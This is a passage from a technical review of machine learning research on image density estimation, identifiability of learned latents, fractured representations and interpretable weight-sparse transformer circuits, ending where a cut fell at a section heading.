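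Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted flows to the 1,792 numbers it produced for each image. Flows trained on faces or house numbers then separated data of the kind they were trained on from other data almost perfectly. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored a random CIFAR-10 image above a random house number 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. These results depend on human labels, because the classifier had already learned from them to distinguish kinds of object. Flows also gave higher scores to their own kind of data on several tables of ordinary measurements, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why such data cause less trouble.

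### Recent measurements of image densities

*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) made it much faster to study densities across a whole dataset. Its network outputs an energy, −log q, for an image at any level of added noise. Training fits how the energy changes with the image, as in a diffusion model, and with the noise level. This leaves the energy's additive constant undetermined. At very high noise the distribution is almost Gaussian, so its entropy is known and can be used to set the constant. The network can evaluate 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while a standard diffusion calculation takes more than three hours.

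To test the energies, Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 greyscale pixels. When each network was trained on 100,000 images, the two gave nearly the same log-density to every image. The results are therefore unlikely to come from chance differences in the training data. The networks have the same architecture, so they could still share a bias, as the researchers acknowledge.

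The log-densities of the test images spanned about 32,000 nats, a density ratio of roughly one followed by 14,000 zeros. In a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions, the log-densities of samples would have a standard deviation of only about 45 nats. Real photographs therefore don't share one typical log-density, which weakens the case for treating an image as unusual because its log-density is far from the average. The images with the highest density show small objects on blank backgrounds, and those with the lowest are full of fine texture. Both kinds appear in the dataset because a detailed texture can vary in vastly more ways than a blank scene, and this extra volume nearly cancels the lower density.

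In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards high-density images that the models do not normally produce. They obtained blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the steering began, although the training data contained no cartoons. On a dataset of faces, they found a 97 per cent correlation between estimated log-density and the amount of information in the image. The follow-up, *Devil is in the Details* (2025), controls how much detail appears by adjusting the log-density during generation.

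*Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) reports that its model gives high density to sharper ImageNet images and low density to blurrier ones, which seems to conflict with Karczewski and colleagues' finding that blurring an image raises its density. Both could be true, because the first result comes from comparing different photographs and the second from altering a single image. For example, a sharp photograph of a small object on a white background may still be simpler than a blurred photograph of a forest.

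Estimation error can be small. *Wavelet-CFM for the extragalactic millimeter-wave sky* (2026) tested a flow on simulated Gaussian sky maps whose exact density was known. Across 1,000 maps, the model's log-density tracked the true value with a slope of 1.007 and was on average 64 nats too low, or 0.002 nats per pixel per field. Gaussian maps are far simpler than photographs, and even accurate densities depend on the choice of coordinates.

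### What a density value can support

The safest use of densities is to compare two models on the same data. A change of coordinates multiplies both models' densities at a given point by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The average difference in log-density therefore shows which model fits the data better, as measured by KL divergence.

But the data must be the same. Guth and colleagues warn that differences in image resizing, the conversion from continuous to discrete values, or the type of estimate can each shift a score by 0.5 bits per dimension or more. Their model scores 3.36 and a published flow-matching model scores 3.31. That gap is far too small to rank them if they were tested under different conditions.

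Comparing explanations of a single image is also reasonable, because the image and its coordinates stay fixed while the explanation changes. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Guth and colleagues to images damaged in different ways, for example by blurring. The model can compute how probable a damaged image would be under each possible kind of damage, and so estimate which kind occurred.

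Calling a single image anomalous requires an assumption about what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh favour dividing the model's density by that of an explicit background distribution, because the ratio does not depend on the coordinates. Using the density alone amounts to assuming a uniform background. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that density is the best possible score under that assumption, but a background that is uniform in one set of coordinates is generally not uniform in another. Researchers have also tried correcting for image complexity and comparing several models. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still starts from the 2018 paradox, and proposes using values from throughout a model instead of one final likelihood.

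Densities may be more informative about whole datasets. In *Shaping Useful Noise*, Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) used the density model of Guth and colleagues to measure how much the spread of log-densities in artificial image collections differed from that in real photographs. They then trained vision networks on nine of the collections. Networks trained on collections that matched photographs more closely tended to classify real images more accurately, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between mismatch and accuracy. Three of the nine collections were noise-like patterns that matched photographs poorly and led to low accuracy. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.55, and six collections are too few to establish a reliable pattern.

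## Does what a model generates fix what is inside it?

Densities can show which of two models fits the data better, but they cannot distinguish two models that fit equally well and work differently inside. Such pairs are easy to construct, most simply by using the fact that a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction.

### The rotation argument

Suppose a model generates images of rectangles from two independent standard Gaussian latents, z₁ and z₂. The first sets how far the rectangle's height is from its average, and the second does the same for the width. A decoder g turns the latents into an image x = g(z). Let U be a rotation.

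1. The density of a standard Gaussian at a point depends only on the point's distance from the centre. A rotation preserves distances and does not stretch space, so Uz has the same distribution as z.
2. A second decoder can undo a rotation before it draws: g′(z) = g(U⁻¹z). If g starts by multiplying its latents by a matrix W, then g′ starts by multiplying them by WU⁻¹, and all its other weights are the same. It is no larger than g.
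3. U⁻¹ is also a rotation. When g′ receives standard Gaussian latents, it therefore passes standard Gaussian values on to g, so the two models assign the same density to every image.
4. A score computed only from the data distribution p and the model's distribution q has the same inputs in both cases, so it gives both models the same value.

The last step applies to likelihood, KL divergence in either direction, and any measure of how realistic or varied the samples are. Even an infinite dataset would not help, because it could determine only the distribution of the data.

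Rotating the latents by 45 degrees gives the mixed latents of the earlier rectangle example, height plus width and height minus width, apart from scale. These are still easy to understand. But with 100 latents and an arbitrary rotation, changing one latent by one unit would typically shift each of the 100 factors by about a tenth of a unit, and few people could make sense of any of the latents.

The argument does not apply to scores that also depend on a model's internals, although some of these scores also fail to distinguish the rotated model from the original. The sum of squared weights, a common training penalty, is the same for W and WU⁻¹ because a rotation does not change the length of a matrix's rows. The sum of absolute weights usually changes. A VAE's training objective depends on its encoder as well as on q, so it can favour one orientation of the latents if the encoder can express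 only certain kinds of uncertainty.

Statisticians know this problem from factor analysis, a linear model in which x = Bz plus noise. In genetics, a researcher might interpret each column of B as a group of genes that act together. Moran and Aragam point out that with Gaussian latents, BP fits the data exactly as well as B for every rotation P, so the data alone cannot determine the groups. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) extend the argument to neural decoders, proving that a model is never identifiable if its latents have the same prior for every example, whatever that prior is.

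### An impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a result about disentanglement in particular. Take two or more independent latents z with a joint density. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f with both of these properties:

- f(z) has the same distribution as z;
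- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j.

The second property means that changing any one latent changes every entry of f(z), so the two sets of latents are completely entangled. The theorem doesn't require Gaussian latents. If the latents are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, one can transform each into a Gaussian, rotate the result, and transform each coordinate back to uniform.

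Suppose a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. The same data could have come from a model whose latents are f(z), and the representation is entangled with respect to those latents. A method that receives only the data cannot determine which model produced it. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled representations without labels requires assumptions about both the model and the data. They allow that it may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit.

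They then tested six existing methods, all of which add a penalty to VAE training. One of them, the β-VAE, changes the weight on the KL term, and most of the others penalise statistical dependence among the latents. The researchers trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven image datasets whose true factors were known. They scored the resulting 12,600 models with six measures of disentanglement.

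The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed. In many cases, a run with a poor setting outscored a run with a good one because of the seed.

Disentanglement measures require the true factors, which a user without labels does not have. Locatello and colleagues therefore checked whether scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and the VAE's bound on log-density, could pick out the disentangled models. They found some correlations but no clear pattern. They also tried choosing settings on one labelled dataset and reusing them. On a new seed with the same dataset and measure, the chosen setting matched or beat a randomly selected model 80.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 59.3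 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent when the measure changed too.

The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent. In many of the methods, stronger penalties generally made random draws from these distributions less correlated, which is what the penalties were directly designed to do. But researchers usually use the means as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew.

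The study used small, mostly artificial images, one architecture and a preset range of penalties, so a different setup might have produced more reliable results. Even so, its finding about seeds weakens any case for a method that rests on a single disentangled model.

### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

In response to the impossibility theorem, researchers have proved many theorems in which extra assumptions make the latents identifiable, usually up to their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each one. Every such theorem relies on an assumption that would fail if the latents were mixed.

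For a linear decoder, it is enough to assume that the latents are independent and not Gaussian. Two independent uniform latents fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where the second coordinate must be near zero whenever the first is near its extreme. The rotated latents are no longer independent, so the assumption rules them out. This assumption is not enough for a nonlinear decoder, which can also undo the stretch, rotate and squeeze procedure that keeps uniform latents uniform and independent.

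#### Auxiliary variables

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) restores identifiability for nonlinear models by using a second variable u, such as the time of recording, observed alongside each example x. The method trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u is randomised. Khemakhem and colleagues adapted the idea to VAEs. They assume that the latents are independent once u is known, that their distributions belong to a standard statistical family whose parameters depend on u, and that different latent values never give the same noiseless output.

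Suppose u records whether a portrait was taken indoors or outdoors. Indoors, pose varies widely and lighting hardly at all, and outdoors the reverse is true. On a plot of pose against lighting, each group forms a long cloud parallel to one axis. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees tilts both clouds, so the latents become correlated within each group, which violates the assumption. If the setting changed only the average pose and lighting, both clouds could be round and the rotation would go undetected. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore recover the latents only up to a linear mixture in general. They can often reduce this to a reordering if they exclude families of distributions in which, roughly, only the mean changes.

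#### Clusters and sparsity

Other results require no auxiliary variable. Moran and Aragam describe work by Kivva and colleagues in which the latents come from a mixture of distinct Gaussian clusters. Arbitrary rotations would disturb the clusters, so the latents are identifiable up to order, scale and shift if the decoder is one-to-one and piecewise linear.

A different approach assumes that the links between latents and data are sparse. In Moran's own work with colleagues, each latent must have "anchor features", observed quantities that depend on that latent alone. In the genetics example, an anchor would be a gene that responds to only one biological process. With further conditions on the decoder and on the correlations among latents, the data then determine each latent up to order and rescaling. The anchors must exist, but the researcher need not know in advance which genes they are.

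#### Interventions

The latents may also influence one another, and a scientist may want to know which causes which. Moran and Aragam report a proof by Squires and colleagues that, even with a linear decoder, finding this out is impossible without at least one intervention on every latent. Buchholz and colleagues show that both the latents and their causal links are identifiable when the decoder is nonlinear, one-to-one and differentiable. They assume that the latents are Gaussian and linked by linear equations, and that for every latent there are data from an experiment that cuts it off from its usual causes. Geneticists can collect roughly this kind of data by disabling individual genes, but it is often unclear which latent an experiment has changed, or even how many latents there are.

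#### Causal minimality

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a theory of text-to-image models. Its guiding principle, causal minimality, is that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. The theory arranges concepts in levels, with the text at the top and the image at the bottom. A higher-level concept such as "bicycle" is an effect of lower-level concepts such as wheels and a frame, and it selects the arrangements in which those parts fit together.

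Their theorem has four conditions:

- The image contains all the information about the concepts, so that a smooth, reversible function connects the concepts at each level, together with some independent noise, to the image.
- The densities linking one level to the next are smooth.
- Changes in a higher-level concept affect its components in sufficiently different ways.
- For each lower-level concept, there is a set of higher-level concepts that have only that component in common. If "bicycle" and "car" share nothing but wheels, for instance, the pair singles out the wheel.

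If the true model meets all four conditions, another model must contain the same concepts at every level, up to order and rescaling, provided that it meets the first two conditions, generates the same images and gives no concept more components than the true model does. The proof works downwards from the text, which acts as an auxiliary variable. Each part of the text narrows down the group of visual concepts it influences, and the overlaps between groups isolate individual concepts. These then serve as the auxiliary variables for the next level. The method cannot separate concepts that always appear together in the data, so if knights always appear with horses, it treats the two as one concept.

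Kong and colleagues applied the theory to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained sparse autoencoders on its activations at three noise levels and used a causal discovery algorithm to link the features. Over 10,000 prompts, switching off the most active feature at the highest noise level changed the images by 0.220 on a measure of perceptual distance, compared with 0.002 at the lowest level. In one example, adjusting a high-level feature altered a cat's whole face, while a low-level one altered only its eyes. Without the sparsity constraint, the graph for the cat became too dense to interpret.

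These results are useful for editing images, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. Earlier studies had observed that diffusion models form overall shapes at high noise and details at low noise. Nobody has a list of the true concepts behind photographs, so nobody can check the four conditions or compare the recovered features with the true concepts. The sparse autoencoders also only approximate the theorem's sparsity constraint, and whether they find the same features each time is a separate question.

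Even when a theorem's conditions hold, people may not be able to understand the latents. Moran and Aragam give the example of principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data, whose factors are well defined but often have no clear meaning. They also note that a label such as "size" could mean physical size, file size or population. Identifiability ensures that there is a definite latent to interpret, but someone still has to work out what it represents.

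### Which solutions training reaches

Training might also favour readable solutions even if no theorem requires them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says of the impossibility result that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled latents z rather than the entangled f(z), even though both explain the data.

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied such preferences in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. They start from a general form of the rotation argument. If a network computes g₁ and then g₂, inserting an invertible function h after g₁ and undoing it before g₂ does not change the output. The ambiguity therefore affects hidden layers, including those of language models, as well as latents.

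The researchers trained their network to return its input unchanged, using examples with random noise added to the correct answers. In one dimension, the network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so every pair with ab = 1 is a perfect solution, such as 1 and 1 or 2 and 0.5. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps and estimates the best direction for each step from a few random examples. The weights quickly reached the curve ab = 1, then drifted along it until a and b were both 1 or both −1.

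The drift comes from the noise in the training steps. On the curve, the average squared size of the gradient from one example is 4(a² + 1/a²), which is 17 when a = 2 and falls to its minimum of 8 when a is 1 or −1. To a first approximation, SGD behaves as if it were minimising

F = L + (η/4) E‖∇ℓ‖²,

where L is the ordinary average loss, η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient from a random batch of examples. L is constant along the curve, so the small second term determines where the weights end up.

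Arditi and colleagues then used 16 dimensions, where a and b become matrices. With equal noise in every direction, the first layer came close to a rotation (sometimes combined with a reflection), and the second layer undid it. SGD thus fixed how much each layer stretches its input but left the rotation undetermined, and this is the ambiguity that makes latents hard to read. Adding weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, made both layers pass their input through almost unchanged. Each layer adds the output of its weights to a direct copy of its input, so this solution has weights near zero.

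When the noise was unequal, the first layer stretched each direction in proportion to the fourth root of its noise variance, so a direction with 16 times the noise variance of another was stretched twice as much. Weight decay reduced this difference but did not remove it. In another experiment, the researchers wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, which does not change the functions the network can represent. The weights then collapsed to zero even without weight decay.

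In the most readable solution here, each layer passes its input through unchanged. SGD reached this solution only in some settings, depending on the noise, the penalty and how the weights were written. The theory identifies the solutions that minimise F but does not prove that SGD converges to them. It covers only small linear networks, although the researchers also saw the collapse in some nonlinear ones. The results show that training can strongly and predictably favour some solutions for reasons unrelated to whether people can understand them.

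### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides a more visible example. It compares two networks that draw practically the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so running it at every pixel produces the complete picture. Such a network is much simpler than an image generator because it represents one image rather than a distribution over images. But the activation of any hidden unit, recorded at every pixel, is also a picture, so a person can see everything the unit does.

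The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and wiring of the underlying networks, which began small and grew over time. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then used SGD to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull.

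In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 different hidden pictures. In the trained network, the hidden pictures are irregular patches with fine, arbitrary detail, and the skull's symmetry seems to appear only at the output.

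The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make one eye wink, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images, a butterfly and an apple. The trained networks remained disorganised when they used a more common type of hidden unit.

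They call the disorganised structure a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one idea, such as the pattern shared by both sides of a skull, with several disconnected mechanisms. "Entangled" means mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations in both large and small models.

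The rotation argument raises the possibility that the trained network contains orderly features spread across its units, which a change of axes would reveal. Kumar and colleagues looked at the activations along axes found by principal component analysis and still found disorder. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained network's did not.

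This one pair of networks is enough to show that very different internal structures can produce the same output, but the broader hypothesis about training needs much more evidence. Kumar and colleagues analyse only three images, all products of human selection. People tend to like symmetry, and in the skull's ancestry symmetry appeared long before the skull did. Breeding therefore gave the bred network a history of orderly variations, while the trained network received a single finished picture with no information about how skulls differ. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but they did not test this. They also judged the hidden pictures by eye and chose which weight sweeps to print, although they say the selection is representative and they released all the others.

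### Does gradient descent have to produce fracture?

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues that training for predictive accuracy systematically produces fractured representations, because many internal arrangements fit the same observations. The paper contains no experiments. Some of the arrangements that fit are fractured, but this doesn't show that training must produce one of them.

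Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that a network's internal organisation depends heavily on its architecture. They kept the special wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised its other weights and trained it with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Some orderly, symmetric hidden pictures emerged, but never the full organisation of the original. They then took a dense trained network and repeatedly removed units that closely duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features.

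Do and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a score. They changed each non-zero weight slightly and used a vision-language model, an AI that can answer questions about images, to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of these weights for which it did. With the same number of weights, networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero, while those pruned by removing duplicate units scored above zero. For each image, scores peaked at a particular number of layers and fell with more or fewer.

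A weight that does nothing would pass the test, because the score measures only whether the picture survives a change, not whether the change is meaningful. Despite this weakness, these experiments count against the idea that gradient descent always produces fracture. So does *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which obtained more regular hidden pictures for the butterfly by also rewarding activations that a second network could compress.

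*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models select the images instead of people. Changing the weights of a network that generated one of the resulting skulls altered the picture fairly smoothly, and most of the results still looked like skulls. But the weights did not correspond to neat features such as an opening mouth, so this skull fell between the two in the original comparison. The skull differed from the one Kumar and colleagues used, and it came from evolution that changed the network's wiring, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the selector from these other differences.

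The hypothesis is least secure when it is extended to large models. Kumar and colleagues treat the picture as a metaphor for everything a language model can do, and look for signs of fracture in how these models behave. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests that it did not use one reliable addition procedure for both, though it could also have made a mistake before it began adding. GPT-4 answered correctly. Kumar and colleagues reply that better training may have hidden the fracture without repairing it, as in the trained skull. That is possible, but it means that correct answers are not evidence for either side.

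Studies of internal computation are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a model trained on the board game Othello, which tracked the board with many narrow rules for particular squares, and on a Claude model that added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the answer's rough size. Both models used a collection of partial methods where a person might expect one general rule. The skull comparison was so clear because it included a second network with the same behaviour and a cleaner internal structure. Neither of these studies had one, so it is hard to know whether training failed to find a simpler solution or whether none exists for a model that must do many things at once.

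## Does training for efficiency make the inside easier to understand?

Training for efficiency can make a network easier to understand, but the effect depends on what the training reduces. Developers call a network efficient when it takes little computation to train, when its latents carry little information, or when few of its units or weights are active.

Reducing the chip time needed for training does not by itself require a network to divide up its work in any particular way. In practice, it often conflicts with using few nonzero weights, because the chips that train networks are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, report that one such chip, the H100, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense matrix multiplication and about 60 trillion on everything else. A network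 whose weights are mostly zero can make little use of the faster circuits, so training it can still take a great deal of chip time.

### Short codes

The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the best-known attempt to get readable latents by limiting information. It changes the VAE objective by one number:

E[log q(x | z)] − β KL(r(z | x) ‖ prior(z)).

Averaged over the dataset, the KL term is an upper bound on how much information the latents carry about the data. The weight on this term, β, is 1 in an ordinary VAE. With β = 4, each extra nat in the term must improve the reconstruction by at least four nats, or the training objective gets worse. Higgins and colleagues found that single latents in their models often controlled one recognisable property, such as the direction a face or chair was pointing. A larger comparison by Locatello and colleagues later showed that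 such results depend strongly on the random seed.

It is puzzling that the latents line up with anything. The prior is a round Gaussian, so the rotation argument seems to apply, and a tighter limit on information doesn't obviously favour one set of axes. Rolinek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) offered an explanation in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. It starts from the encoder's diagonal posterior, which gives each latent its own spread and so cannot express uncertainty that is correlated between latents.

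1. The encoder adds noise with standard deviation σⱼ to latent j. Suppose that changing this latent by one unit moves the image a distance aⱼ in pixel space. For a Gaussian decoder with unit variance, the noise then costs about ½aⱼ²σⱼ² in reconstruction.
2. When σⱼ is small, the KL penalty contributes about −β log σⱼ, so a more precise latent costs more.
3. The total is lowest when σⱼ² = β/aⱼ². Substituting this back leaves a cost of β log aⱼ for each latent, plus a constant. The sum over latents is β times the logarithm of the product of all the aⱼ.
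4. Rotating the latents changes this product. It is smallest when the latents move the image in perpendicular directions.

Suppose changing height by one unit moves the image by 3, and changing width by one unit moves it by 1 in a perpendicular direction. The product of these distances is 3. After a 45-degree rotation, each latent moves the image by √5, or about 2.24, per unit, and the product is 5. The rotated model's loss is therefore higher by β log(5/3), or about 0.51β nats per image. With an encoder that could express correlated uncertainty, the loss would not increase, and the preference for one set of axes would disappear.

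The alignment therefore comes from a simplification that designers made in the encoder to make the calculation easier, and it has little to do with human concepts. If height and width each moved the image by 2, every rotation would give a product of 4, so training would not favor separating them. If two properties that people distinguish change overlapping sets of pixels, perpendicular directions may mix them. Principal component analysis has the same limitation.

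### Few active units

In 1996, Olshausen and Field tried a different kind of economy in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties*. They described each small patch of a photograph, I, as a weighted sum of learned patterns φᵢ and minimised

‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ).

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. In the second, S is a function such as |a| or log(1 + a²) that penalizes many small coefficients more than a few large ones. Over many patches, the procedure finds the best coefficients for each one and then adjusts the patterns slightly. The sparse autoencoder objective has the same form, with a layer's activations in place of the image.

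Penalizing the sum of the coefficients' absolute values distinguishes between rotated codes. If one pattern with a coefficient of 1 reproduces a patch, a code rotated by 45 degrees needs two coefficients of about 0.71. The sum of squares is 1 in both cases, but the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41.

When trained on photographs of natural scenes, the model learned patterns that look like short edges, each with its own position, orientation and width. They resembled the patterns that best excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals, whereas principal component analysis of similar patches gives wave-like patterns that spread over the whole patch. A person can describe one of the edge patterns in a few words and see exactly what it contributes, because the model adds the patterns together. However, each pattern describes only a local piece of a picture, and one layer of them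 does not represent faces or bicycles.

### Three features in two dimensions

Olshausen and Field could use as many patterns as they liked. When a layer has fewer units than there are useful features, the pressure can run the other way. Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a small network that squeezes a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then tries to recover it as

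ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network could give the first two features a unit each and drop the third. Its best output for the third feature is then always p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p).

It could instead store the features as three arrows 120 degrees apart:

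- feature 1 as (1, 0);
- feature 2 as (−0.5, 0.87);
- feature 3 as (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two different arrows is −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, Wᵀh is (1, −0.5, −0.5). With b = 0, the ReLU removes the negative values and the output is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.5. If all three are present, the arrows cancel, the output is zero and the error is 3. The average error is therefore

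3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

Rare features can share space because they are seldom active at the same time. When p is 0.05, the error from sharing is about 0.0039, compared with 0.0475 for dropping a feature. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and above that, dropping the third feature gives the smaller error.

Fitting three features into two units makes the units harder to interpret. The first unit is at 1 for feature 1 and at −0.5 for either of the others, so someone looking at it alone sees it respond to all three. In the arrangement that drops a feature, each unit has one plain meaning. Elhage and colleagues found the same shift in trained networks with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. Training kept the two most important features on separate axes when all five were always present, but arranged all five as a pentagon when each was absent 90 per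 cent of the time.

Limited width therefore favors mixed units. Limiting the number of weights can have the opposite effect if adding units carries little penalty. The three arrows need five non-zero weights in W, whereas a layer with three units could store the same features without error using only three non-zero weights, one per feature.

### Transformers with few weights

Gao and colleagues built transformers with sparse weights on this principle. Weight sparsity differs from the sparsity of Olshausen and Field's codes, in which few units are active at a time. A layer with few active units can still connect every unit to every unit in the next layer. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains why sparse weights are attractive. If we take the network's own units as the features, few nonzero weights guarantee few interactions between features.

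The models have the general design of GPT-2, an early language model, and learn to predict Python code. After each training step, the procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The number of weights kept falls gradually over about the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A milder rule sets three in four activations to zero.

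To compare models, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the next token must be one of two options, such as a single or double closing quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performs it. Their pruning method gives each node (a hidden unit or another single channel in the network) a switch, and adjusts the switches by gradient descent to reduce both the task error and the number of nodes left on. A switched-off node stays fixed at its average activation on ordinary text. A circuit's size is the number of non-zero weights connecting its nodes.

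Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that had comparable loss on general code. At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The model could still do the task when they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average, but performance collapsed when they fixed only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network running.

#### What the circuits look like

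The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head (a component that fetches information from earlier positions) uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

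Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. For the same number of brackets, the average falls as the text gets longer, from 0.2 for two opening brackets in 10 tokens to 0.02 for two in 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

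This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than the 16-fold reduction, which measures only size, because a reader of the explanation learned something new about how the whole model behaves. The evidence is narrow, though, because the researchers interpreted circuits for only three tasks, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took about a day of work. Even there the parts were not fully separate. The string circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network.

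Making circuits smaller can also make them less interpretable by other measures. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could be reduced to two values, on and off, which would remove the need to explain its exact strength. Allowing more non-zero weights generally made this easier but also made the circuits larger.

#### The cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a given total size, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally enlarged the circuits. The researchers do not expect sparse models ever to match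 the most capable dense ones.

As a possible way around this, they trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its activations to those of an existing dense model and back. In one test, they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel and translated the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

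### Small circuits that mislead

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, and some sparse models also had smaller circuits on the third. But the pruning method could also produce circuits for things the model had never learned.

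In the ordinary version of one task, the model completes a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still produced a circuit that gave these answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the ordinary task. Choosing which of thousands of nodes to switch off is a form of training, so the remaining circuit can do something the original model did not.

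Pruning could also change a node's role. One node in a pruned circuit identified questions, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. Another test used sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun always refers to the first. Drori pruned using only pairs of opposite gender, where a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The original model gave the correct pronoun for 81 per cent of such sentences, so it must have been using a different method.

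Drori mostly set pruned nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The problem came partly from a step that rescales activations to a standard size. When most of the network is off, this step amplifies whatever remains, so a few nodes can seem to have more influence than they do. Preventing this amplification made the circuits much larger but did not reliably make them generalise better.

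These results cast doubt on the pruning method, and Drori says they have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. But they weaken the 16-fold figure as evidence of understanding, since a smaller circuit does not necessarily describe the model better. This criticism applies less to the prediction about long lists, because Gao and colleagues confirmed it in the unpruned model.

### Measuring single weights

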